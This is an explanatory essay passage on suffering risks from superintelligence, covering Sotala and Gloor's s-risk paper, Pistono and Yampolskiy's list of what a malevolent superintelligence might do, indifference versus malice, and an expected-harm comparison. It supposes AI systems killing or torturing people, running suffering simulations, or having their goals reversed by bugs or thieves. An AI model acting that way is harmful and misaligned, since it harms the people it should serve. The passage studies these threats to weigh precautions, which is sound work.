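In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor discuss suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. They treat these separately from extinction because extinction ends suffering along with everything good, whereas an s-risk could mean misery for vast numbers of beings over an immense period. Preventing extinction doesn't necessarily prevent this, since people might survive into a world that was worse than none. Even a superintelligence without malice could cause such suffering. For example, an indifferent one might run billions of detailed simulations for research, and the simulated minds might suffer.

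Unlike Sotala and Gloor, Pistono and Yampolskiy rank killing all humans as worse than torturing them in their list of what a malevolent superintelligence might do, because extinction can't be undone. But they also suggest that the superintelligence might make the torture infinitely long, which couldn't be undone either. Their ranking makes sense if people might one day escape the torture, but if it never ended, most people would probably agree with Sotala and Gloor that it was worse than extinction.

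### How likely is malice, and how much worse would it be?

A superintelligence is much more likely to endanger people through indifference than through malevolence. Nearly any mistake in a powerful machine's goals could make people an obstacle to it, whereas a malevolent machine must have the specific goal of harming them. The known ways such a goal could arise are that someone wants the machine to have it, which is rare, that a bug produces it, which would be easy to notice, or that a model adopts a malicious character, which developers have so far been able to train away. However, current models learn from human writing, which is full of cruelty, so they can probably acquire malice more easily than a machine whose goals came from somewhere else.

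The severity of the outcome could make up for its rarity. If an indifferent catastrophe has a 10% chance and a badness of 1, and a malevolent one has a 0.01% chance but is 1,000 times as bad, the two contribute equally to the expected harm:

0.1 × 1 = 0.0001 × 1,000.

If the malevolent outcome is only 100 times as bad, it contributes a tenth as much. Nobody knows either the probability or the multiplier, so we can't use this calculation to decide which danger deserves more attention. Anyone can make a remote possibility dominate the result by imagining a horrible enough version of it. But it would be a mistake to ignore the worst outcomes just because they are unlikely, particularly if some precautions against them require few resources.

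Yudkowsky has suggested that, as a precaution, developers could give an early superintelligence a limited task instead of a description of everything people value. If a bug or a thief then reversed its goal, the machine might still kill people, but it would not contain a detailed account of what they most want to avoid.
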